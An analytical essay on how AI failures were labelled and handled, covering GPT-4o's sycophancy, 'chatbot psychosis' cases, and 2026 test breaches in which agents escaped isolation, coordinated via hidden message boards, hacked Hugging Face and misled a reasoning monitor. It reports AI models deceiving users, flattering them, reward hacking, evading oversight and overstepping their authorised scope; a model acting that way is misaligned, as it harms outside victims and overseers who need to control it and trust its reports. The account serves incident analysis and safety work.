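Five months before the Assistant Axis paper, Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) described a way to find a separate direction, or vector, in a model's activations for each character trait. An automated system takes the name and description of a trait, writes prompts that encourage or discourage it, and subtracts the model's activations under one set of prompts from those under the other. The researchers concentrated on three traits, which they called evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination. When they added the hallucination vector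 to a model's activations, the model began to make things up. This approach treats hallucination as a trait of the model's character, which a developer could reduce by the same method as sycophancy.

The researchers tried three uses for the vectors on two small open models. They could detect a trait as it appeared, since the vector became active before the model gave the bad answer. They could also suppress a trait after training, but that made the model less capable. Adding the unwanted vector during training worked better, because it let the model fit bad examples without changing its own character. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. They could also predict which training examples would strengthen a trait. In a large collection of real chats, some requests for romantic roleplay strengthened sycophancy.

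Anthropic introduced this research with Bing's threats as Sydney and Grok's posts as "MechaHitler", and described both as personality changes. A 2025 InfoQ report on the research added ChatGPT's sycophancy to the list. When Anthropic presented the Assistant Axis in January 2026, it also mentioned models that resort to blackmail in hypothetical scenarios, and asked whether the assistant had "wandered off stage". Seven months earlier, it had published its own blackmail tests under the name "agentic misalignment".

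The new explanation came with new remedies: monitoring a model's character while it runs, screening its training data and correcting its character during training. It also suggested that fixing such failures might fall to interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network. Anthropic filed the research under interpretability, and participants in its fellowship programme led it. Interpretability researchers had played no visible part in the repairs to Bing or Grok.

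Nobody has shown that these remedies would have prevented either incident. Anthropic's researchers experimented on other models and used Sydney and Grok only as illustrations. In Grok's case, a monitor might have detected hostility before the first post, because persona vectors respond to system prompts as well as conversations. But xAI had traced the behaviour to a few lines of instructions, and deleting them was quicker than building a monitor.

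By the time researchers relabelled the incidents as persona drift, Microsoft had long since limited the length of Bing's chats, and xAI had rewritten Grok's instructions. Neither company used the term in its first explanation. Microsoft came closest, writing that Bing had departed from its "designed tone". News reports about chatbots also seem almost never to use the term. A typical article, CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, is about "AI delusions". The label can't have determined who handled these failures, because nobody was using it at the time.

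### GPT-4o: the flattery that testers noticed

The sycophancy episode at OpenAI is better documented than most, because the company published two explanations and The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users immediately complained that the model flattered them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential.

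Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company called the update "overly flattering or agreeable", blamed adjustments to ChatGPT's "default personality" and promised to "realign the model's behavior". The explanation used the language of personality and alignment but didn't mention persona drift.

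The cause was in training. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI still edited the prompt first, as other companies had often done.

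Staff had noticed the problem before the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the new version felt off. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. But when OpenAI tested the new version with a small share of users, they preferred it and were more likely to return to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and OpenAI released it.

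OpenAI's account differs on one point. The company wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If the employees are right, they were using the correct label before the release and it changed nothing. But if the company is right, the word "tone" may have made the problem sound like a matter of taste, and a more alarming word might have had more effect. In both cases, the testers had only their own judgement to offer, while the numbers from users were favourable.

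They also had no formal power to stop the release. The tests a model had to pass before OpenAI released it mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track its progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. A tendency to flatter therefore couldn't hold up a release at OpenAI the way a weakness to jailbreaks could.

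After the rollback, OpenAI announced these changes to its launch process:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' judgement.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

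This is fairly good evidence that a category can affect who gets to act, at least before a release. Once "personality" is on the list of concerns that can block a launch, a tester who says a model feels wrong can invoke a procedure. But the category was added only because of a public failure, and these were promises about future launches.

The repair was also incomplete. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, was one of the updates Sam Altman had publicly called too sycophantic. The company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in science, mathematics and coding.

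Others soon described the episode in terms of personality. On the day of the second explanation, Willison (2025) called it "an AI personality bug". VentureBeat used it to introduce Anthropic's persona vectors, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* discusses it alongside Sydney as part of the history of model personality. OpenAI had restored the earlier version before any of them wrote.

"Persona drift" would have been a poor description, because the update changed GPT-4o's default character rather than making it leave that character during a conversation. Activation capping holds a model near its default, so it might have kept GPT-4o flattering people. Persona vectors suit the case better, since a developer could use them to check, before training, whether examples with a thumbs-up would strengthen sycophancy. OpenAI hasn't said whether it does this.

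### "AI psychosis": a label for the user's condition

People use "AI psychosis" and "chatbot psychosis" for cases in which a user develops or deepens delusions while talking to a chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Lu and colleagues used the term for conversations like the one in which Qwen encouraged a delusion. In covering their research, PPC Land presented the Assistant Axis as a warning about AI psychosis.

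A record exists of how OpenAI's support staff classified one such case. In May 2025 ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could break the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Brooks had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025), and stopped believing this after about three weeks with help from Google's Gemini chatbot.

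Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read more than a million words of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). When Brooks asked for the episode to be reported to OpenAI, ChatGPT replied that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about a "deeply troubling experience". The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored. Brooks answered, "This is not about personality changes", and asked for the trust and safety team or the legal team. The second reply discussed hallucination and advised him to approach ChatGPT critically and press the thumbs-down button on bad answers. He wrote again with more detail but still received no sign that anyone who could change the product had read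 his report.

The same conversation has now had at least four descriptions, and Lu and colleagues' simulation suggests a fifth.

| Description | Who used it | Response it brought or would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Personal settings | OpenAI support, first reply | Change the name and stored memories |
| Hallucination | OpenAI support, second reply | Read critically and rate bad answers |
| Psychological harm | Brooks | Trust and safety or legal staff, at his request |
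| Chatbot psychosis | Adler | Honest answers about ChatGPT's abilities, better support staffing |
| Persona drift | Lu and colleagues, for a similar simulated chat | Activation capping |

Brooks's emails are the most direct evidence that classifying a report can keep it from the people who could act on it. But the support team chose the classification, and Brooks's wording apparently made little difference, even though he named both the harm and the team he wanted. The replies look like standard answers, and Adler notes that OpenAI receives an enormous number of questions and that many support staff aren't equipped to handle a crisis. The team may have picked the closest standard answer, in which case the label depended on which replies were available.

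### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's leaders also received warnings directly. In March 2025, before the sycophantic update, Altman and others got puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few deputies. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later described their subject as "new behaviour we hadn't seen before", so senior staff had no established label for the reports when they arrived.

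The company's existing categories affected which problems it could detect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and wasn't yet searching conversations for distress. In June, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told colleagues what his team was doing to protect vulnerable users. The route is therefore partly documented, from the chief executive's inbox to his lieutenants and, by June, to work in the safety department.

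Safety researchers who had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a study of heavy users suggested reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions. According to a passage of the Times article posted by MIT Media Lab, they weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small. OpenAI acted on the suggestion only months later, after reports of severe effects on users. The researchers knew what change they wanted and which team could make it, but they lacked influence.

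In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how common these conversations were. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With more than 800 million weekly users, Platformer calculated, that meant about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. The estimates are based on signs in text, not diagnoses, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's illness.

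OpenAI's announcement referred to "sensitive conversations" and avoided the popular label, which Raicu used to discuss the same announcement in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. OpenAI still organised the work by the user's condition, with separate categories for psychosis and mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. It defined each category, had clinicians review the definitions, and then retrained the model and changed the product. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

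The categories helped bring in the clinicians, who wrote ideal answers and rated the results. They compared more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so even the experts had no single standard for a good reply. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the update raised the share of acceptable replies from 27% to 92%. OpenAI also made its written rules for the model more explicit about not affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress.

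A label for the model's fault would not have led people to all of these remedies. The parental controls that OpenAI introduced after the Raine lawsuit can alert a parent, and OpenAI says its later Trusted Contact feature lets adults choose someone for a similar purpose. Both are designed to involve another person when a conversation still goes badly. The evidence that such protections work is mixed. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found in October 2026 that safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens didn't work as promised. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of staff who can't keep up with the disturbing messages they have to review.

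ChatGPT's personality remained partly a commercial question. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Turley told all employees that users weren't connecting with the safer chatbot. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Customers can now choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky". When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, protests from its admirers made national news.

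Outside experts still saw a weakness in GPT-5 that was close to what researchers call persona drift. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose lab helped test the model, praised its individual answers but said it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. If Vasan's criticism still applies, parental alerts and better crisis advice won't fix the problem, because the model has to recognise the pattern before either can help.

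## The 2026 test breaches: the same events under two diagnoses

Outsiders supplied most of the new labels for the Sydney and Grok failures, long after the repairs. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each changed their diagnosis of a failure within about six weeks, while their staff were still working on it. During cybersecurity tests, models at both companies had entered real systems belonging to outside organisations. These cases come closest to a natural experiment on the effect of a label, because the diagnosis changed while the events stayed the same. The experiment is imperfect because both companies also kept learning more about what had happened.

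### Anthropic's three diagnoses

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own breach, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. A week later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model while it works. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected to the internet. On this account, Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise because it had good reason to think they were.

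The phrase comes from a list of differences between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's. Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's models had broken out of isolation, while Claude had used a connection that people had left open. The label therefore also distinguished Anthropic from a competitor.

By 31 August, Anthropic's diagnosis had changed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a failure of operational security plus two alignment issues: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during the institute's own testing, where staff had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic didn't say that this case changed its mind, but a connection left open by mistake could no longer explain all the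 cases.

On 9 September Anthropic published a full assessment, which added a fourth incident from January. Anthropic called the models' behaviour misaligned in two ways, biased reasoning and recklessness. It still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The earlier diagnosis and the added one of misalignment could both be true.

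### What changed the diagnosis

In July, Anthropic had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation. It later conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Most of the new evidence came from the same records, which researchers replayed from various points with small changes.

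The run by Mythos 5 worried the researchers most. They showed each piece of evidence from that run to a separate copy of the model, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at about 1% of its steps. In another test, the researchers strengthened the evidence that the target was real just before a harmful step. Mythos 5 then noted that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took the step about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. It abandoned the step every time only when the researchers inserted a flat statement that the target was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

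A model that had merely been misled should change course when the evidence improves. Mythos 5 mostly didn't, which is the best reason to prefer the September diagnosis. But the replays have weaknesses. They start in the middle of a run, so the model may be continuing what it was already doing, and Anthropic used other models to grade most of the results. The researchers found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

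When researchers replayed the run from the moment Anthropic's most recent model realised its target was real, the model backed off only about one time in twenty. This result weakened one of the most reassuring points in the July account, where Anthropic had stressed that the model stopped by itself once it realised this.

Another finding would fit the label "drift". The researchers inserted a reminder of which systems the exercise covered. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. This resembles the instruction drift that Li and colleagues measured in ordinary conversations. Anthropic called the pattern a "momentum effect" and thought it might have contributed to the biased reasoning. Someone who had called it drift might have proposed repeating the reminder, which a product team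 could easily do, but these figures suggest it would have to appear at nearly every turn.

### Which remedies came before the new label

Anthropic announced many of its remedies together on 31 August, including some that it had adopted months before anyone there knew about the breaches.

| Date in 2026 | Remedy | Anthropic's public diagnosis at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | Undid three days of a model's training after signs of reward hacking | None: breaches not yet discovered |
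| April | Froze changes to training environments for about a month; began a company-wide security effort | None: breaches not yet discovered |
| 23 July | Stopped all cybersecurity tests | None |
| 30 July | Promised more training, more monitoring and stricter checks on outside testers | Operational failure |
| August | Blocked escape attempts as they happened; strengthened isolation; paused riskier training environments; set rules for outside testers | Operational failure, until the 31st |
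| By 9 September | Added tests for the specific behaviours before release; continued to expand alignment training | Biased reasoning and recklessness |

The April freeze came about three months before Anthropic first described the breaches under any label, so it was not a response to the new diagnosis. It is the easiest step to mistake for one because it was alignment work. A training environment is a practice task with automatic scoring, and by spring Anthropic was producing these faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to tasks that didn't work.

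The promise of 30 July is equally hard to reconcile with the routing explanation, because calling the failure operational evidently did not keep it away from the people who train the models. In the same post that called the incidents operational, Anthropic wrote that the lengths to which Mythos 5 had gone fell short of ideal behaviour and that it would "focus more training" there. Anthropic was also already discussing an outside review.

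The steps that look new in September follow more from the findings than from the label. Anthropic added a test in which a misconfigured exercise has no permitted solution, a situation it had never tried before. It also checked a monitor that reviews records afterward and found that the monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 run, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% without it. Anthropic said it would make the monitor harder to mislead. An engineer looking only for the open connection would have had little reason to check the monitor.

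The biased reasoning had also begun to decline before Anthropic started measuring it closely, which it did when it investigated the breaches. On a ten-point scale where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored below 2. Anthropic tentatively attributes the decline to other changes in training, including a wider range of exercises in good behaviour.

Anthropic could have used some of those exercises earlier. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with a few early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. There was weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic chose that version. It now considers this a mistake and no longer thinks the exercises were particularly to blame for the laziness. "Lazy" is also a label, and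 it makes stopping look like a defect, but the employees' experience probably influenced the choice more than the word did. The chosen version also scored only slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time.

Anthropic says its security team directed the April security effort, which involved roughly 150 product engineers, and that its alignment training and reinforcement learning teams are working together on better environments. It doesn't name the teams behind most of the other changes. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, whose test environment was involved, was still conducting its own investigation at the end of July.

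### OpenAI's early warnings

OpenAI has published more than most companies about what its staff knew before a failure became public. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed AI agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using a shared software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

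On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they knew about and built a replacement. Testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders overseeing the response were not aware of the message board and what it meant, although responders had found it eight days earlier.

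The agents had a new message board by 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own models until 20 July.

The early July repairs were a sensible response to a security incident. They removed the access that responders had found but didn't change the models. The agents that set up the second board were running on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. Rebuilding the service deleted the messages, but the model had probably already learned to look for such a channel.

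### From "cyber incident" to misalignment

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack in an announcement it filed under "Security". Sam Altman called the attack a "significant security incident" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The August account used different terms.

| | 21 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "An unprecedented cyber incident" | Actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" |
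| Explanation | Models "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal | Reward hacking, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and goals picked up from other agents |
| Remedies | Stricter infrastructure controls, a joint investigation and a report to the software's vendor; a brief mention of alignment | Stronger isolation, monitoring of the models' reasoning, new alignment training and rules for escalation |

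In July, one day before OpenAI announced the "cyber incident", it published its post about the "misaligned actions" of a long-running model. That model had also escaped its test environment and had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted. OpenAI therefore described two escapes in two days under different labels. The most obvious difference is that the "cyber incident" had a victim, which had already announced a security incident of its own. Google's bounty rules similarly treat a failure as a security matter when it reaches somebody else's account or data.

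The work on the breach moved towards alignment well before the public label did. By 24 July a spokesperson was calling the breach "an important moment for AI safety" (Fortune, 2026). On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. From 29 July it had outside researchers on its premises to study the agents' behaviour, and by 18 August it had said that it paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026). The August label looks like a result of this work, since people who study model behaviour had been working on the breach for four weeks by then.

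They had also found problems that a list of software flaws would not have shown. Cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. The test was also partly at fault. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now rewards models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely, which closely resembles the credit for "I don't know" that Kalai and colleagues recommend as a remedy for hallucination.

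Some outsiders had reached the alignment diagnosis much sooner. On 22 July Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, argued that better infrastructure and safeguards would not be enough and that the training had to change, though he added that nobody knew how to change it. OpenAI's August plan includes both safeguards and training changes. According to the plan, adding ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software, which the tests had left out, could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. This reduction would require no new training, but it is little evidence of how the model would behave if someone left those protections off again.

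### Were the models only following instructions?

Some security specialists rejected the alignment diagnosis. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, said of OpenAI's breach that the model "was doing what it was asked", and the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward agreed. If they are right, the instructions were at fault, and whoever writes the tests should fix them.

The agents' reasoning counts heavily against this. One of them described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside the intended scope, then carried on to get a solution. Others, under the same kind of instructions, read the message board and refused to take part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 700 agents joined the attack, and documents agents doing so despite recognising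 that it was out of scope. It also reports that agents researched how to disguise the way they had obtained their answers, which they would have had no need to do if they thought they were following instructions.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* gives an explanation that is partly consistent with Stamos's point. It treats the breach as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators never intended. On this view, the AI was pursuing a goal that people gave it, but its training made it ready to do so by any route.

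Stamos's argument fits Anthropic's incidents better. The prompts told Claude to break into something, set no limits on where it could look and wrongly stated that it had no internet access. Opus 4.7 is the clearest example. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, and in replays it was much less likely to attack if there were hints that nobody had given permission. Clearer instructions might have been enough for that model, but they would have been less dependable for Mythos 5, since the effect of a reminder faded within three turns.

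Anthropic could act before the argument was settled. It asked outside testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment, and to confirm that each exercise has a solution. It also continued to expand its alignment training.

### A protocol for failures that fit no category

Of these companies, OpenAI admits most directly that existing labels can fail to get a problem to the right team. Its technical report says agents can behave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It also says that recognising and handling such behaviour may take specialists from alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages of a model's training).

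In response, OpenAI will add a misalignment protocol to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will set severity levels, each with a required response, and will cover problems that employees notice as well as automatic alerts. It will also specify which teams must take part and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

In the part already in use, automated monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before this rule, the test went on because on-call staff saw no need to stop it.

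This arrangement should make the first label matter less. Responders can observe the proposed triggers, such as agents coordinating without permission or getting round another company's security controls, so nobody has to decide whether the behaviour counts as misalignment before escalating it. The alerts go to researchers and security engineers together, so a wrong first label doesn't send the case to only one group. The label still matters somewhat because "misalignment" now has its own procedure, much as "personality" became a possible reason to block a launch after the GPT-4o episode.

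Much of the protocol was still a plan in August. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors with this incident in mind. Monitors that can detect agents passing notes to each other may miss new tactics.

### What outsiders have checked

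Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, where the company gave them more than a thousand full records of agents' work. Their report is good evidence about the agents' behaviour, but it did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, its planned remedies or the warnings in May. The evidence for what staff knew on 27 June and 5 July therefore comes mainly from the company's own account, though that account is hardly self-serving.

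In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to records from beyond the period of the incidents. METR appears not to have published the results by early December. It has published two other assessments of Anthropic since the agreement, but neither tests the September diagnosis. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only a report Anthropic wrote in August. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Removing evidence in the same way could make the incident report hard to judge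 when it appears.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September. A company can confirm an intrusion without diagnosing its cause, so these cases are further evidence that such breaches happen, but not evidence about labels. METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, and it wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

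Politicians took up the breaches as a security matter. METR's president spoke about them on 30 September to a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The hearing's title referred to "AI Agent Attacks". The word "attack" may have helped bring the subject to that committee, but a homeland security committee would naturally describe whatever it took up in those terms.

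### Label, missing information or slow escalation?

In Anthropic's case, missing information explains most of what went wrong. The earliest breach was in January, but nobody at the company noticed any of the breaches until July. It had mostly been checking samples of its test records afterwards, and the first two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed either. Once staff found the breaches, they stopped the tests before settling on a diagnosis. The July label may have made the problem look smaller to the public for about a month, but there is little sign that it delayed the repairs.

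OpenAI had more information and used it badly. The team that saw the agents' messages in May doesn't seem to have mislabeled them, but what it saw didn't reach the leaders who needed it in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The second criticism fits 27 June best, because the responders that day knew about the message board, so missing information can't fully explain their advice. OpenAI hasn't explained it. The responders may have expected a test of hacking to produce some hacking, and so classified the activity as normal without considering which kind of failure it was. A rule that required a justification for continuing would probably have helped more than better labels.

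The case that the label affected the response is strongest for 5 July. Opening a security incident brought in people whose job is to fix vulnerabilities, and they fixed the ones they found. If OpenAI had also opened a misalignment incident, an alignment researcher might have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone were helping each other, and testing might have been paused for longer than two days. But the leaders in charge didn't know about the message board, the one fact that would have justified the second label, and the company had no agreed procedure for using that label. A security team that knew about the message board could also have kept the tests off without a misalignment incident.

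## What the press and incident databases record

Investigators at Anthropic and OpenAI could read full records of what their agents had done. Most other people learned of the breaches from headlines, and anyone who studies them in a few years will probably start with an incident database. The label can change at each step. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to an operational failure. By 7 August, the press was using "going rogue" often enough that Fortune published a column against the phrase. On 1 September, the OECD's incident monitor listed the same events as a malfunction. "Operational failure" implies that the people who set up the tests were the cause, "going rogue" implies that the model was, and "malfunction" could mean either.

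Descriptions of Bing's threats in 2023 changed in a similar way. Microsoft wrote that its chatbot had departed from its "designed tone", while Evan Hubinger called it misaligned. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that human editors compile mainly from news reports, titled the case "Bing Chat Tentatively Hallucinated in Extended Conversations with Users", according to an appendix by Richards and colleagues. The title is closest to the remark by Microsoft's technology chief about a "hallucinatory path". A researcher who searched the database's titles for "misaligned" would miss this case, one of the best-known examples.

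### "Going rogue" and its critics

Ahmed (2026) argues in the Fortune column *‘Going rogue’* that such phrases are convenient for AI companies, because the people who build agents seem less responsible if the public believes that the agents act autonomously. He objects to "escape" for the same reason, and to "hallucinate" for a model that gives a wrong answer. He quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who calls the result "accountability laundering", in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can each say that nobody yet knows who is responsible.

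Ahmed also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said the agents in Anthropic's incidents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". This was close to Anthropic's own account at the time. Seth's wording is plainer than "going rogue", but it too makes a claim about the cause, and Anthropic's later replays suggest this claim was wrong for at least one model.

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies the argument to law and policy. A statute that says "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between a program producing an output and an official choosing to act on it. Claims that use human verbs are also hard to test. A supplier learns less from a contract for a system that can "see an apple" than from one that sets the image conditions and the tolerable error rate. Brookings wants laws to use verbs such as "classify" and "rank",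 and to name the companies involved.

It also objects that "hallucination" groups very different problems, including missing source material, unclear prompts, tampering with the training data and plausible text that nobody checked. These differences matter when assigning repairs. A product team can supply missing sources or rewrite a prompt, but fixing tampered training data requires security staff as well as the people who train the model.

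The evidence that these words shift blame is weaker. Brookings cites research showing that people respond socially to machines, and that human-like voices and names increase trust. Those studies concern product design, and the experiments on blame described earlier didn't test "rogue" or "hallucinate". Judges have used "hallucination" in hundreds of rulings and still penalised the lawyers who relied on the false citations.

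There is also a reasonable case for the shorthand. Brookings accepts that it is vivid and may be harmless in conversation, and that some of the terms have technical origins. In early AI research, for example, an "agent" was a system that selected actions to score well on some measure. Seth said that people naturally use human terms because the systems are so complicated. A shared word also helps people find related cases, and Damien Charlotin's list of court rulings would have been harder to compile without one. A short headline can still name the company responsible, as Axios's "Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing" does.

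No published analysis of AI news seems to have counted how often the four labels appear. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and synthetic media, and tracks whether each theme's share is rising, falling or intermittent. It can show that journalists are writing more about cyberattacks, but not whether they blame a hacker, a company or a rogue model.

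### What the databases have room for

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and its editors turn them into short entries. The current rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) call for a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and the alleged developer, deployer, harmed parties and systems. Editors may add a note, but they are supposed to keep a source's rhetoric out of the entry, so a headline about a rogue model shouldn't by itself lead them to use a similar title.

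In the bleach case, an editor would list the AI company as developer, the retailer as deployer and perhaps "chatbot users" as the harmed group. The case counts as an incident because of the night in hospital; if the customer had ignored the advice, it would usually count only as an "issue" or a product error. The guide also normally excludes hallucinations that stay inside tests or private drafts. The database therefore shows only how often somebody reported that a hallucination had consequences, not how often models hallucinate.

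None of the standard fields records a cause, but Atherton and McGregor suggest three ways of looking at an incident, as misuse, failure or a security problem. A deepfake scam is misuse, a legal tool inventing a citation is a failure, and an attacker manipulating a support chatbot into handing over an account is a security problem. These categories are aids to thinking, and an incident can fit more than one.

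Other researchers have added causes to some entries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", because outsiders often can't establish the cause. At the time, the scheme covered 188 of more than 750 incidents. It works poorly for deepfakes and other misuse, where the technology may have worked as its makers intended.

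A second catalogue, the AIAAIC repository, also relies on public reports. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) classifies 202 of the repository's privacy and ethics incidents by cause and responsible entity, because the researchers thought existing schemes covered both inadequately. The catalogues are difficult to combine because they differ in structure and detail and have no common set of categories, as *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) points out.

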